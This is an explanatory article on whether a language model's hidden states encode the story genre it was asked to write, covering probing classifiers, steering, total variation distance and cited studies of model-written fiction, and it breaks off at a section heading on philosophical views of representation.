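# Do a Language Model's Internal Representations of Genre Reflect the Genre It Was Told to Write?

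## What are genre conditioning and probing?

Genre conditioning is any method of making a language model write a story in a particular genre. The simplest method is to ask for the genre, such as science fiction or romance, in the prompt. Probing is a way of studying what happens inside the model. A researcher records the numbers the model computes as it processes text, then trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as genre, from those numbers alone.

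An appealing inference links genre conditioning and probing: if a model's stories differ according to the genre it was told to write, the model must represent genre internally. Whether this follows depends largely on what "represent" means. It could mean only that some pattern in the model's activations varies with the genre, or that the model has a distinct internal variable for genre which controls what it writes. An argument that is good enough to support the weaker claim may be far from enough to support the stronger one.

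The instructions "Write a science fiction story about a lighthouse keeper" and "Write a romance story about a lighthouse keeper" differ only in genre. The first might produce a keeper who tends a beacon on a shipping lane between planets, and the second a keeper who shelters a stranded sailor and falls in love with her. One story of each kind is weak evidence of the genre's effect, because a model's output varies from run to run even with the same instruction. With many stories of each kind, any systematic difference between the two sets comes from the genre words. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) used basic prompts to generate 100 chapters per genre from each of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, for a total of 1,500 chapters.

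### From instruction to story

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words before it. In practice, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a story, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The context for each new token therefore contains both the instruction and everything the model has written so far. Jurafsky and Martin call this conditional generation.

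The instruction can therefore affect the story in two ways. Halfway through the lighthouse story, the words "science fiction" are still at the top of the context, and the next-token probabilities can depend on them directly. The probabilities can also depend on them indirectly, through the text already written. Once the word "airlock" has appeared in the third sentence, it would make further science fiction likely even if someone deleted the instruction.

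Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs to thousands of entries, and each layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

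where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at one token position after layer $\ell$. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Attention carries information between positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the mechanism: for the token at position $i$, each attention head computes a set of weights over positions up to and including $i$, takes the weighted sum of the (transformed) vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the hidden state at $i$. This is how the word "romance" in an instruction can affect the hidden state at the four-hundredth token of the story. Nothing flows in the other direction. The hidden state at the word "romance" is the same whatever story follows, since attention covers only the current and earlier positions.

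After the last layer, $L$, the model converts the hidden state into the next-token distribution:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

Here $x_{\le t}$ stands for all the tokens up to position $t$, LN rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. In a model with fixed weights, the instruction can affect the next token only through hidden states. The formal version of the inference from outputs to internal states relies on this fact.

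### Ways of conditioning a model

The most familiar form of conditioning is an instruction, which states the genre in ordinary words that the model has been trained on in many other texts. Instructions work as well as they do because of instruction tuning, a stage of training that Jurafsky and Martin describe, in which the model learns from hundreds of thousands of questions and other instructions paired with responses.

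A model can instead learn genre labels in training. Developers put a short marker in front of every training text, one for science fiction and another for romance, and the model learns what kind of text tends to follow each. When someone later starts a text with the romance marker, the model writes romance. The marker could be an arbitrary symbol rather than an English word, in which case the model can only have learned what it signals from the texts that came after it.

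With fine-tuning, the genre doesn't have to appear in the context. A developer trains an existing model further on, say, several thousand romance novels, which changes its weights. The model then responds to "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper" with a romance, even though the prompt doesn't ask for one. A romance-tuned model and a science-fiction-tuned one are therefore two different networks, whereas giving one model lighthouse instructions that name different genres produces two runs of the same network.

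The remaining method, steering, adds a chosen vector to the hidden states during generation to see how the output changes. Researchers often compute this vector by subtracting the average hidden state under the romance instruction from the average under the science fiction instruction. A change in the output shows that a pattern of this kind can affect what the model writes. Because the experimenter added the vector, the change does not by itself show that the same pattern arises when a user asks for science fiction.

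### Requested genre, text genre and hidden state

Three symbols keep the parts of the argument separate. $G$ is the requested genre, the one that the instruction or label names. $X$ is the story text, meaning the words of the story written so far, without the instruction. $H$ is the hidden state at one token position and one layer. If the weights and the rest of the instruction stay fixed, then the hidden state at story token $t$ and layer $\ell$ is a function of the other two:

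$$H_{t,\ell} = f_\ell(G, X_{1:t})$$

Text genre is the genre that a reader or classifier assigns to the text $X$, whatever the instruction was. It has no symbol because it is a judgement about $X$.

The requested genre and the genre of the text often agree, but they can differ. Suppose the model receives the romance instruction and writes a space adventure in which the keeper lives alone on an asteroid, fights off pirates and keeps the beacon lit, and nobody falls in love. Then $G$ is romance, but any reader would call $X$ science fiction. $H$ depends on both, and the definitions don't determine whether a classifier applied to $H$ would predict romance, matching the request, or science fiction, matching the text. On stories where the model did follow the instruction, a classifier that recovers the requested genre and one that recovers the text's genre would make identical predictions. So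 the better a model follows instructions, the fewer of its stories can distinguish the two classifiers.

The opening of a story poses a milder version of the same difficulty. "The keeper climbed the stairs at dusk, as he had for thirty years" could begin either story. The text has no clear genre yet, even though the model was told which genre to write before it started.

Genre is hard to label even when people agree on what a text says. It depends on a mixture of setting, plot, vocabulary, tone and how booksellers would shelve the book, and the importance of each varies by genre. Science fiction is defined mainly by its premise of imagined science or technology and its consequences, often in the future, while romance is defined mainly by a plot that centres on a love relationship and usually ends hopefully. A love story between two keepers of an orbital beacon belongs to both genres, and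 paranormal romance is an established subgenre based on such mixtures. A classifier that separates science fiction from romance may have picked up the setting, the emotional tone or a few telltale nouns, and you can't tell which from its score.

Researchers also use "genre" to mean different things. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise "genre" from a model's activations, but the classes in the dataset they built themselves were instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative and code. Narration from both lighthouse stories would fall into the narrative class. Success on those classes is evidence about text type, and any conclusion about story genre needs a further argument.

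### Training and scoring a probe

The classifier in such experiments is called a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines it as a classifier that maps a model's intermediate representations to some property, such as a part of speech. The language model stays fixed while the probe trains. Probing requires access to the hidden states, which in practice means the model's developer must have released its weights. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues chose Mistral-7B because its weights are open. Outsiders cannot record the hidden states of GPT-5, so the evidence on how stories differ and the evidence on what hidden states contain may well come from different models.

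For the lighthouse example, a researcher could generate 1,000 stories under each instruction and record one vector $h$ per story, always from the same layer. The vector might come from a fixed token position or, as with the text chunks of Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues, from an average. Each vector gets a label $y$, which is 1 if the request was for science fiction and 0 if it was for romance. A linear probe then estimates the probability of science fiction with the logistic formula:

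$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probe has one weight in $w$ for each entry of the hidden state, plus a constant $b$. For example, if the hidden state had only two entries, $h = (1, 0.5)$, and the probe had $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$, then $w \cdot h + b$ would be 1.5. Since $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, the probe would estimate an 82% chance that the request was for science fiction. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a state lies.

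Training means finding the $w$ and $b$ that make the correct labels probable. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which probes for whether a sentence is grammatical, minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the $N$ training examples, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The same method extends to more than two classes, so it can handle more than two genres. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), for instance, uses a nine-way probe to tell which of nine sentences the experimenters had injected into a model at an earlier layer.

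The probe tests for requested genre if the label $y$ comes from the instruction, and for text genre if $y$ comes from readers who classify the finished stories. The vectors and the formula are the same in both cases.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a couple of thousand training stories almost perfectly even if the pattern it finds is a fluke, so its accuracy has to be measured on held-out stories, which were not used in training. All the vectors from one story have to go in the same set, either training or held-out, because otherwise the probe could do well by recognising the story rather than its genre. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* takes this precaution in one experiment by grouping its data by passage, and in another draws its training and test sentences from separate pools. The equivalent for genre would be to train on stories about lighthouse keepers and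 test on stories about bakers.

Choosing the layer can also inflate a score, because someone who tries every layer and reports the best test result has used the test set to help pick the probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts from hidden states whether a model will succeed at a task, chooses the layer and token position using separate validation data, then evaluates the chosen probe on the test set only once. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports results for every layer instead of choosing one.

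The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out stories that the probe labels correctly. It means little without a chance level for comparison. With equal numbers of science fiction and romance requests, guessing gives 50%. When the classes are unequal, a probe can beat random guessing by always choosing the largest class. The class counts that Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues list for their dataset add up to 3,238 text chunks, of which 1,159 are instructional. A probe that ignored its input and always answered "instructional" would be right 36% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing at random among the five classes.

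They therefore score their probes by macro F1. The F1 score for a class combines precision and recall. For romance, precision is the share of the probe's "romance" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual romance cases that it identifies. Suppose the held-out set contains 100 stories of each genre, and the probe predicts "romance" 90 times, 80 of them correctly. Precision is 80/90, or 0.89, and recall is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, twice the product divided by the sum, which is 0.84. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The probe that always predicts "instructional" drops to about 0.11 on this measure.

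Genre is decodable when a probe predicts it from hidden states better than a stated baseline. Chance is the weakest baseline because a classifier that sees only the story's words might also beat it, so careful studies add stronger controls. Even with those controls, a probe's success does not establish that the language model uses the information in its own predictions, because the probe and the model are trained separately. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of probing. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that probes could recover the carried digits in an arithmetic calculation, but it likewise does not infer that the direction they found has any causal role.

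To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, an experimenter has to interfere with the model, by steering or by ablation. Ablation removes or silences a component or a direction in the hidden states to see what the model can no longer do. According to Ferrando and colleagues, the replacement value may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a different input, but zeros can push a model into states it never normally reaches, which makes any later failure hard to interpret. If a researcher removes the probe's direction $w$ and the lighthouse romances are as romantic as before, the model either did not use that direction or carried the same information somewhere else.

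## Do stories written under different genre instructions differ?

Inferring a model's internal states from its stories first requires that the stories change when the genre in the instruction changes. If they barely changed, the model could be ignoring the requested genre, and its output would give no reason to look for a representation of it. A good test needs many stories from prompts that differ only in genre, and a measure of difference that doesn't rely on someone who already knows which genre the model was told to write.

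*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) provides examples of such prompts, though they vary text type rather than story genre. The two prompts in each of its 450 pairs differ only in the kind of text requested, as in "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". The pairs cover 90 topics in five wordings each. Experiments on story genre have mostly changed other things along with the genre, which limits what their results can prove.

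### Early ratings of GPT-3

*Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of GPT-3 on stories in six genres: historical fiction, literary fiction, science fiction, mystery, dystopian fiction and horror. The prompts asked for stories about lovers, cats, survivors or no particular subject, and the model produced ten outputs per prompt. Paid raters saw each story with its prompt and rated, from −2 to 2, how much they agreed that the story fulfilled the genre request. All six genres had positive average ratings, from 0.70 for historical and literary fiction to 1.57 for dystopian fiction. Science fiction averaged 0.97.

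The science fiction score depended heavily on the subject. Stories about cats scored 1.5, but stories about lovers scored between 0.37 and 0.9 depending on the wording of the prompt. Romance was not one of the six genres, but the word "lovers" suggests it and may have made the stories less like science fiction. The evidence is weak, because each prompt had only ten stories and the standard errors were large. Lu and colleagues saw similar clashes between subject and style elsewhere in their results, and suspected that the model relied on spurious correlations between the two.

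The raters knew which genre had been requested, so their scores measure whether a story was acceptable as science fiction, but not whether a reader could have picked it out from a mix of genres, which is a harder test. The raters also agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### Science fiction and mysteries from GPT-5

*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, by Matthew Wilkens of Cornell University, makes a much larger comparison, covering 3,800 chapters, with a measure that doesn't depend on raters. The basic prompts said only "Write the first chapter of a ... novel", with the genre filled in. The complex prompts told the model to act as an expert novelist, gave it a short biography of an imaginary author, and asked it to plan the book and its characters before writing the chapter. GPT-5 wrote 2,300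 of the chapters from complex prompts, which asked for literary fiction that might win a prize in 1,400 cases, science fiction in 450 and mystery in 450.

Wilkens used a separate model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, to turn every chapter into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. He instructed the model to take account of subject matter, style and narrative form. The embeddings are computed from the finished text, not from GPT-5's hidden states. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The human-written books used for comparison came from CONLIT, a collection of 2,754 contemporary English-language volumes.

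The complex-prompt chapters for each of the three genres were closer, on average, to human books of that genre than to those of any other. Chapters aimed at prizewinning fiction, for example, had an average similarity of 0.541 to prize-nominated novels, 0.500 to human mysteries and 0.467 to human romances. No model in the study wrote romance, so the results don't test the contrast between science fiction and romance. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) provides both labels for human-written stories by mapping the tags on Reddit stories to four broad genres, including romance and science fiction.

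The effect of prompt complexity is clear from the averages for GPT-5:

| Genre | Texts | Similarity within the set | Similarity to human books of the genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | Human | 0.653 | – |
| | Complex prompts | 0.601 | 0.554 |
| | Basic prompts | 0.665 | 0.511 |
| Mystery | Human | 0.647 | – |
| | Complex prompts | 0.610 | 0.564 |
| | Basic prompts | 0.657 | 0.486 |
| Prizewinning fiction | Human | 0.635 | – |
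| | Complex prompts | 0.580 | 0.541 |
| | Basic prompts | 0.682 | 0.525 |

Chapters from basic prompts are more like one another and less like human books. The raw similarities are hard to compare across rows, because a tightly packed set and a scattered one behave differently. A simple formula corrects for this. If every embedding has length 1, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the average similarities within two sets and $s_{AB}$ is the average similarity between them, then the squared distance between the two sets' average embeddings is

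$$d^2 = s_A + s_B - 2s_{AB}$$

For science fiction, $d^2$ between GPT-5's chapters and the human books is 0.601 + 0.653 − 2 × 0.554 = 0.146 with complex prompts and 0.296 with basic ones, about twice as large. The genre effect is also easier to see with $d^2$. For the complex-prompt chapters aimed at prizes, it is 0.133 to human prize-nominated novels, 0.227 to mysteries and 0.250 to romances.

These figures come from the complex prompts, though, which differed in more than genre. The imaginary authors' biographies were modelled on real authors in the target genre, so a science fiction prompt also described the life and work of someone who resembled a science fiction writer. The biographies had a strong influence. Prize-style chapters that shared a biography had an average similarity of 0.71, compared with about 0.6 in general. The basic prompts avoid this problem because they differ only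 in the genre words. But for the chapters written from them, Wilkens gives the similarities within each set and to human books of the same genre, which don't show how far apart basic science fiction and basic mystery are.

It would still be very surprising if the genre words had no effect. GPT-3 already satisfied most raters in 2023, and GPT-5 is a far stronger model. But the study did not measure how much of the difference is due to those words alone.

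### An instruction that left no measurable mark

Some instructions seem to leave the text almost unchanged. For 1,200 of the 1,400 prize-style chapters, the model was told to write as if in a particular year from 2005 to 2016 and to avoid later events. For the other 200, it was given no year. Average similarity was 0.580 within the dated chapters, 0.581 within the undated ones and 0.580 between the two sets. By the formula above, $d^2$ is 0.001, which is smaller than the error that rounding could introduce. Wilkens found no statistically significant difference.

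The comparison pools all twelve years, but this probably does not hide large differences between years, for example between chapters for 2005 and 2016. Large differences would make the dated chapters more scattered than the undated ones, and they are not. A more likely explanation is that the model had little to imitate. Human prize fiction from before and after 2011 is also nearly indistinguishable on the same measure.

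Still, a null result on an embedding doesn't prove that the texts are the same. Suppose every dated chapter had mentioned its year once, in a newspaper headline, and no undated chapter had mentioned any year. A reader could sort the two sets perfectly by looking for a year, but one headline in 10,000 words would hardly change the embedding. We can safely conclude only that the year had no effect on the broad features that the embedding captures.

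The year directive is a useful contrast to genre for the argument about internal states. GPT-5 received the year as plainly as the genre, and its hidden states may well have differed as a result, but nobody could infer that from these measurements of the chapters.

### How far stories vary with the request

Another study, *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues, 2026), included genre in the model's input and tested for its effect. It gave four models a genre label and the first sentence of a work of public-domain fiction, and had them write four chapters. Each model produced 1,000 stories in English and 1,000 in German. A classifier sorted each sentence by how it treats space. A sentence in which a keeper climbs the stairs and trims the lamp counts as "action space", while one in which fog presses in on the tower and darkens his mood counts as "perceived space".

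In English, genre had a statistically significant effect on both perceived space (chi-squared = 18.63) and action space (chi-squared = 23.14). These results are limited evidence about the effect of genre instructions. Rohrbacher and colleagues coded genre only as "novel" or "other fiction", because most of the finer genres had too few stories, and they estimated one genre effect for human and model texts together. The models also received an opening sentence from a book of the genre with each label, so a model that ignored the label could have picked up the genre from the sentence. Whether the writer was a human or one of the four models had a much larger effect, with a chi-squared statistic of 2,509 for perceived space (on four degrees of freedom, compared with one for genre). In English, all four models used more perceived space than the human authors did.

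Models' strong habits may lead them to tell much the same story whatever the request. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four models with five prompts and found that 11 words occur in 88.3% of them. The words include the names Elias and Elara, the clockmaker's profession and lighthouses. If a model uses these words in both science fiction and romance, they carry no information about which genre was requested, though the rest of the story may carry plenty.

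Most research on how similar models' stories are doesn't answer this question, because it compares stories written from the same prompt. *Echoes in AI* (2025), for example, uses 100 continuations that GPT-4 wrote for one short story by Kafka. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, along with human stories for each, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. An automated judge read a reference story and two candidates for the same prompt, then chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. For most of the models, when the reference was by a model, the judge chose another story by that model in 80 to 90% of comparisons. When a human wrote the reference, the judge chose another human's story in only 30.8%.

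This kind of sameness could make genres easier to tell apart if a model has one stock plot for science fiction and another for romance, since a reader who has seen a few stories of each could quickly sort the rest. It could make them harder to tell apart if the model uses the same stock plot for both.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the relevant comparison in *Narrative Flattening* because they vary the context. They had four versions of one OLMo model, saved at successive stages of training, continue the openings of human stories from three sources: *The New Yorker*, a corpus written in guided workshops, and a free self-publishing site. They measured how much the continuations' style differed between sources, using a distance between sets of embeddings that is near zero when the sets match. The largest distance between any two sources was 0.61 for the human continuations and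 0.01 for the fully trained model's. The share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity varied across sources by 17.8 percentage points in the human continuations and 3.3 points in the fully trained model's.

So a model can receive very different contexts and respond in almost the same style. But the three sources are not genres, and the fully trained model got the same instruction for all of them. The style embeddings are also designed to ignore content, so a continuation about a spaceship and one about a wedding could score as nearly identical. This roughly fits the GPT-5 results, where the embedding covered both subject matter and style, and genre instructions may change what happens in a story much more than how the model writes it.

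### The best possible classifier

Average similarities don't reveal how often someone could tell from a story which genre the model was asked for. Total variation distance does. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the model writes story $x$ when told to write science fiction, and $Q(x)$ the probability when told to write romance. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 if the two instructions produce every story with equal probability, and 1 if no story can come from both.

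Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose the instruction and shows you only the story. Your best strategy is to guess whichever instruction makes that story more probable. You will be right with probability $\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \max(P(x),Q(x))$. Since the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, and $P$ and $Q$ each add up to 1, this simplifies to

$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}$$

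To see how it works, sort the lighthouse stories into four kinds, with invented probabilities:

| Kind of story | Told to write science fiction | Told to write romance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space adventure | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Love story in space | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Love story on Earth | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Quiet routine of a keeper | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The differences add up to 1.30, so the total variation distance is 0.65. Someone who knows only the kind of story can therefore identify the instruction with at most 82.5% accuracy. A love story in space doesn't help them, even if readers firmly agree on its text genre, because both instructions produce it equally often.

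A story's full text shows its kind and other details too, so the distance between the distributions of complete stories is at least 0.65 in this example. It could be higher if, for instance, space love stories written for the romance request spend longer on the first kiss. The distance can't shrink as a story gets longer, because the longer text includes everything in the shorter one. It might be 0.1 after an opening sentence that would suit either genre, which allows 55% accuracy in guessing the request, and 0.9 by the last page, which allows 95%.

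If a model drew from the same stock of stories 90% of the time, whatever the genre, and followed the instruction perfectly the other 10%, the distance between two genres would be 0.1. The best possible accuracy at identifying the requested genre from one story would be 55%. With enough stories, a statistical test would still clearly detect the difference between the two sets. Genres can therefore differ significantly, as in the studies above, even if a single story is a poor guide to which one was requested.

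Calculating the distance exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every possible story, which is infeasible, but a classifier gives a lower bound. If it correctly identifies the request for a proportion $a$ of new stories, the distance is at least $2a-1$, so 90% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.8. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the distance is small, because a better classifier might succeed where that one failed.

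The ceiling also applies to probes trained on re-reading, in which a researcher feeds a finished story back to the model without its instruction. The hidden states then depend only on the text, so a probe cannot identify the requested genre more accurately than the best possible text classifier. Hidden states recorded while the model writes can also depend directly on the instruction. If the true ceiling for complete lighthouse stories were 82.5%, and a probe trained on the states recorded during writing reached 95% on new ones, the extra accuracy could not have come from the words of the story.

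## Does a difference in output prove a difference inside the model?

If a model with fixed weights writes different kinds of story when told to write science fiction and when told to write romance, its hidden states must differ somewhere. But almost any change to an instruction, even an added comma, changes the hidden states. The existence of a difference is therefore no reason to think that it has much to do with genre as readers understand it.

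### From stories to hidden states

Let $g$ be the requested genre. The probability that the model writes a particular story is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the instruction and the text so far:

$$P(x_{1:n} \mid g) = \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} p(x_{t+1} \mid g, x_{1:t})$$

If the two instructions gave the same next-token distribution after every possible opening, each story would have the same probability under both, because a story's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities. So if the total variation distance between the two distributions of stories is above zero, the next-token distributions differ after at least one opening, which may be the empty one before the first word.

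At that point the two runs have the same weights and the same story text. The next-token distribution is $\operatorname{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$, where $h_L$ is the final-layer hidden state at the latest token. Only $h_L$ can vary between the runs, so if the distributions differ, $h_L$ must differ too.

As a small example, suppose a model has a hidden state with three entries, a vocabulary of three words, and no rescaling step. The score of "airlock" is the first entry, the score of "locket" is the second, and the score of "door" is always 0. The third entry affects no score. After "The keeper opened the", let $h_L$ be $(2, 0, 5)$ in the science fiction run and $(0, 2, 5)$ in the romance run. Softmax turns scores of 2, 0 and 0 into probabilities of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so "airlock" has a probability of 0.79 in the science fiction run and 0.11 in the romance run, and no single hidden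 state could have produced both.

The argument holds only if the weights stay fixed. Two fine-tuned models could have identical final states and still give different distributions if their unembedding matrices $W_U$ differ. The distributions themselves must also differ, not just two stories sampled from them.

### Why the converse fails

Two runs can have different hidden states but identical next-token distributions. In the example, changing the third entry of the hidden state from 5 to −5 leaves the three probabilities the same. Adding the same constant to every score also leaves the softmax output unchanged, so scores of (2, 0, 0) and (7, 5, 5) give the same distribution.

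Real models come close to having entries like the third one. In GPT-2, $W_U$ turns 768 numbers into 50,257 word scores. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) measured how strongly the matrix responds to each of a set of perpendicular directions in the hidden state, and found almost no response to about a dozen of them. Some of the model's neurons write almost exclusively to these directions.

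A difference inside a model can affect how it works even if it leaves the next word unchanged. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, studied the 5% of directions that have the least effect on word scores. They gave models passages containing a false fact and tested whether the models preferred the passage's answer to the one learned in training. Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases. This fell to 22% when the researchers shuffled the low-effect components among token positions in layers 20 to 23. Shuffling other directions, with equal damage to the model's general predictions, reduced it only to 81%. The effect on Llama-3.1-8B was smaller, from 83% to 65%. The later layers evidently use these components to draw on the context, even though the components contribute little directly to the word scores. A genre instruction is also part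 of the context, but the experiment did not include one.

So a hidden state could encode the requested genre throughout a long stretch of story in which the next word would be the same for either genre, and nobody could detect it from that part of the output.

### Different prompts almost always give different states

A model's internal states differ for nearly any two prompts, whatever it writes. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard transformer with randomly initialised weights and ordinary training, two different prompts lead to different final states at the last token with probability one. Someone would have to build an exception deliberately, for example by giving two words exactly the same starting vector. The researchers also compared the last-token states for 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs,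 and found no matches in any model they tested. At the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a match was 0.000001.

"Write a romance" therefore produces different hidden states from "Write a romance, please" or "Write a love story". GPT-5's states almost certainly differed with and without a year in the prompt, even though the chapters didn't measurably differ. In this sense, inferring different states from different outputs is valid but unnecessary, because the difference in prompts is already enough to infer them.

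A more interesting claim would be about a pattern across many hidden states. For example, requests for a romance, a love story and a novel about two people falling in love might all move the hidden state in a similar way, while requests for science fiction move it differently. Neither the output argument nor the theorem implies that such a pattern exists.

### What the difference might consist of

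The output argument works on one opening at a time. After "The keeper opened the", the science fiction instruction might favour "airlock", and after "Above the sea hung two", it might favour "moons". The hidden states could differ in unrelated ways in the two cases, with no shared component that anyone would call genre. The formula shows how little a single case establishes. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of $W_U$ for two words, then

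$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = (w_a - w_b)\cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_L)$$

If the science fiction instruction raises the odds of "airlock" over "locket", the rescaled final states must differ along $w_{\text{airlock}} - w_{\text{locket}}$. In the three-word example, the left side rises from −2 under the romance instruction to 2 under the science fiction one, but this concerns only two words at one position.

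The argument also doesn't show that a difference exists at a middle layer or at the other positions in the story. The starting vector for "the" in "The keeper opened the" doesn't depend on the genre, so the difference must enter through attention to earlier positions, which could happen at any layer. A model might use attention to retrieve the word "romance" from the instruction only at layer 30, and only when the next word depends on it. A probe at layer 15 in the middle of an uneventful sentence would then detect at most a trace of the genre. Even that trace might come from a difference in position, because "science fiction" is probably longer in tokens than "romance", which would place every word of the story slightly later in the context.

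There is some evidence that positions differ in this way. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tested whether a model would do a task without examples if it received the hidden state at one token from a run with examples. This worked only for states from certain tokens, although a classifier could tell which of 14 tasks the model was doing from hidden states throughout the context. If genre instructions work similarly, a probe could identify the requested genre at a position whose hidden state couldn't make the model write in that genre.

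A difference inside the model also doesn't have to be linear. Suppose two entries of the hidden state are always both 1 or both −1 under the science fiction instruction, and always have opposite signs under the romance instruction. The science fiction states are then (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the romance states are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any straight line misclassifies at least one of the four, so no linear probe can separate the genres, even though the product of the entries is always 1 for science fiction and −1 for romance. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that most research on language models assumes that the variables they compute with have a linear form. It cites small recurrent networks that provably break this assumption, but no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable nonlinearly. Experience therefore makes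 linear probes a reasonable bet for genre, but a difference in output gives no further reason to expect a linear difference inside the model.

Finally, the states in the argument all come from runs with an instruction, so it implies nothing about re-reading. A model that always looked up the genre in the instruction would have no need to work it out from the story. (Whether predicting text well would give it another reason to do so is a separate question.)

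### A model with two word lists

The remaining gap is between genre and vocabulary, and an invented model shows how wide it can be. The model computes ordinary word scores from the story so far. Its final hidden state also has two extra entries, $s$ and $r$. A science fiction label sets $s = 1$ and $r = 0$, a romance label does the reverse, and without a label both are 0. The model adds $3s$ to the score of every word on one fixed list (airlock, orbit, android) and $3r$ to the score of every word on another (locket, kiss, wedding). With four possible words after "The keeper opened the", the probabilities might be:

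| Next word | Ordinary score | No label | Science fiction label | Romance label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 2 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| letter | 1 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| airlock | 0 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| locket | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

The total variation distance between the two output distributions for this one word is 0.61, so someone who saw only the word could identify the label about 81% of the time. The hidden states differ too, as they must. A probe that computes $s - r$ gets 1 under the science fiction label and −1 under the romance label, at every position in every story. It is 100% accurate on new stories, including ones about bakers, and on identical text under the two labels.

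We can now remove the label and give the model a story that begins "The keeper's fourth copy asked whether it would hurt to be switched off." Any reader would guess science fiction, but the story contains no listed words. Both $s$ and $r$ are 0, so nothing in the model distinguishes this story from a romance, and the probe can only guess.

The flaw is harder to catch if a listed word in the text also switches on $s$ or $r$, as a label does. The probe then works on finished stories without any label. If 95% of stories in each genre contain a word from their own list and none from the other, the probe gets those right and half of the rest, for 97.5% accuracy. It would score about that well on a random set of held-out stories. Only a test set of stories without the listed words would show that it does no better than chance on them.

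Steering wouldn't expose the problem either. Raising $s$ from 0 to 1 in an unlabelled run increases the probability of "airlock" from 0.08 to 0.64, and setting it back to 0 removes the effect, so the model does use $s$. But $s$ tracks a label or a set of words, and calling the label "science fiction" doesn't give the model a concept of science fiction.

The toy model shows that different outputs don't logically guarantee a general representation of genre, but nobody suggests that GPT-5 works this way. A list of words would put an airlock in the lighthouse but would not produce a plot about two people falling in love. More impressive outputs can still be evidence for a general representation. Yetman (2025) makes this kind of argument in *Representation in large language models* against the view that language models merely look up memorised patterns. One of his cases is Othello-GPT, which was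 trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Its developers retrained it without a quarter of the tree of possible games, and 99.98% of its moves were still legal when they tested it on ordinary games. Memorised transcripts could hardly account for that. For genre, one could ask for science fiction but forbid the most telling words. If readers still recognised the stories as science fiction, that would rule out the two-list explanation, though longer lists or lists of phrases might explain the result.

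### What philosophers require of a representation

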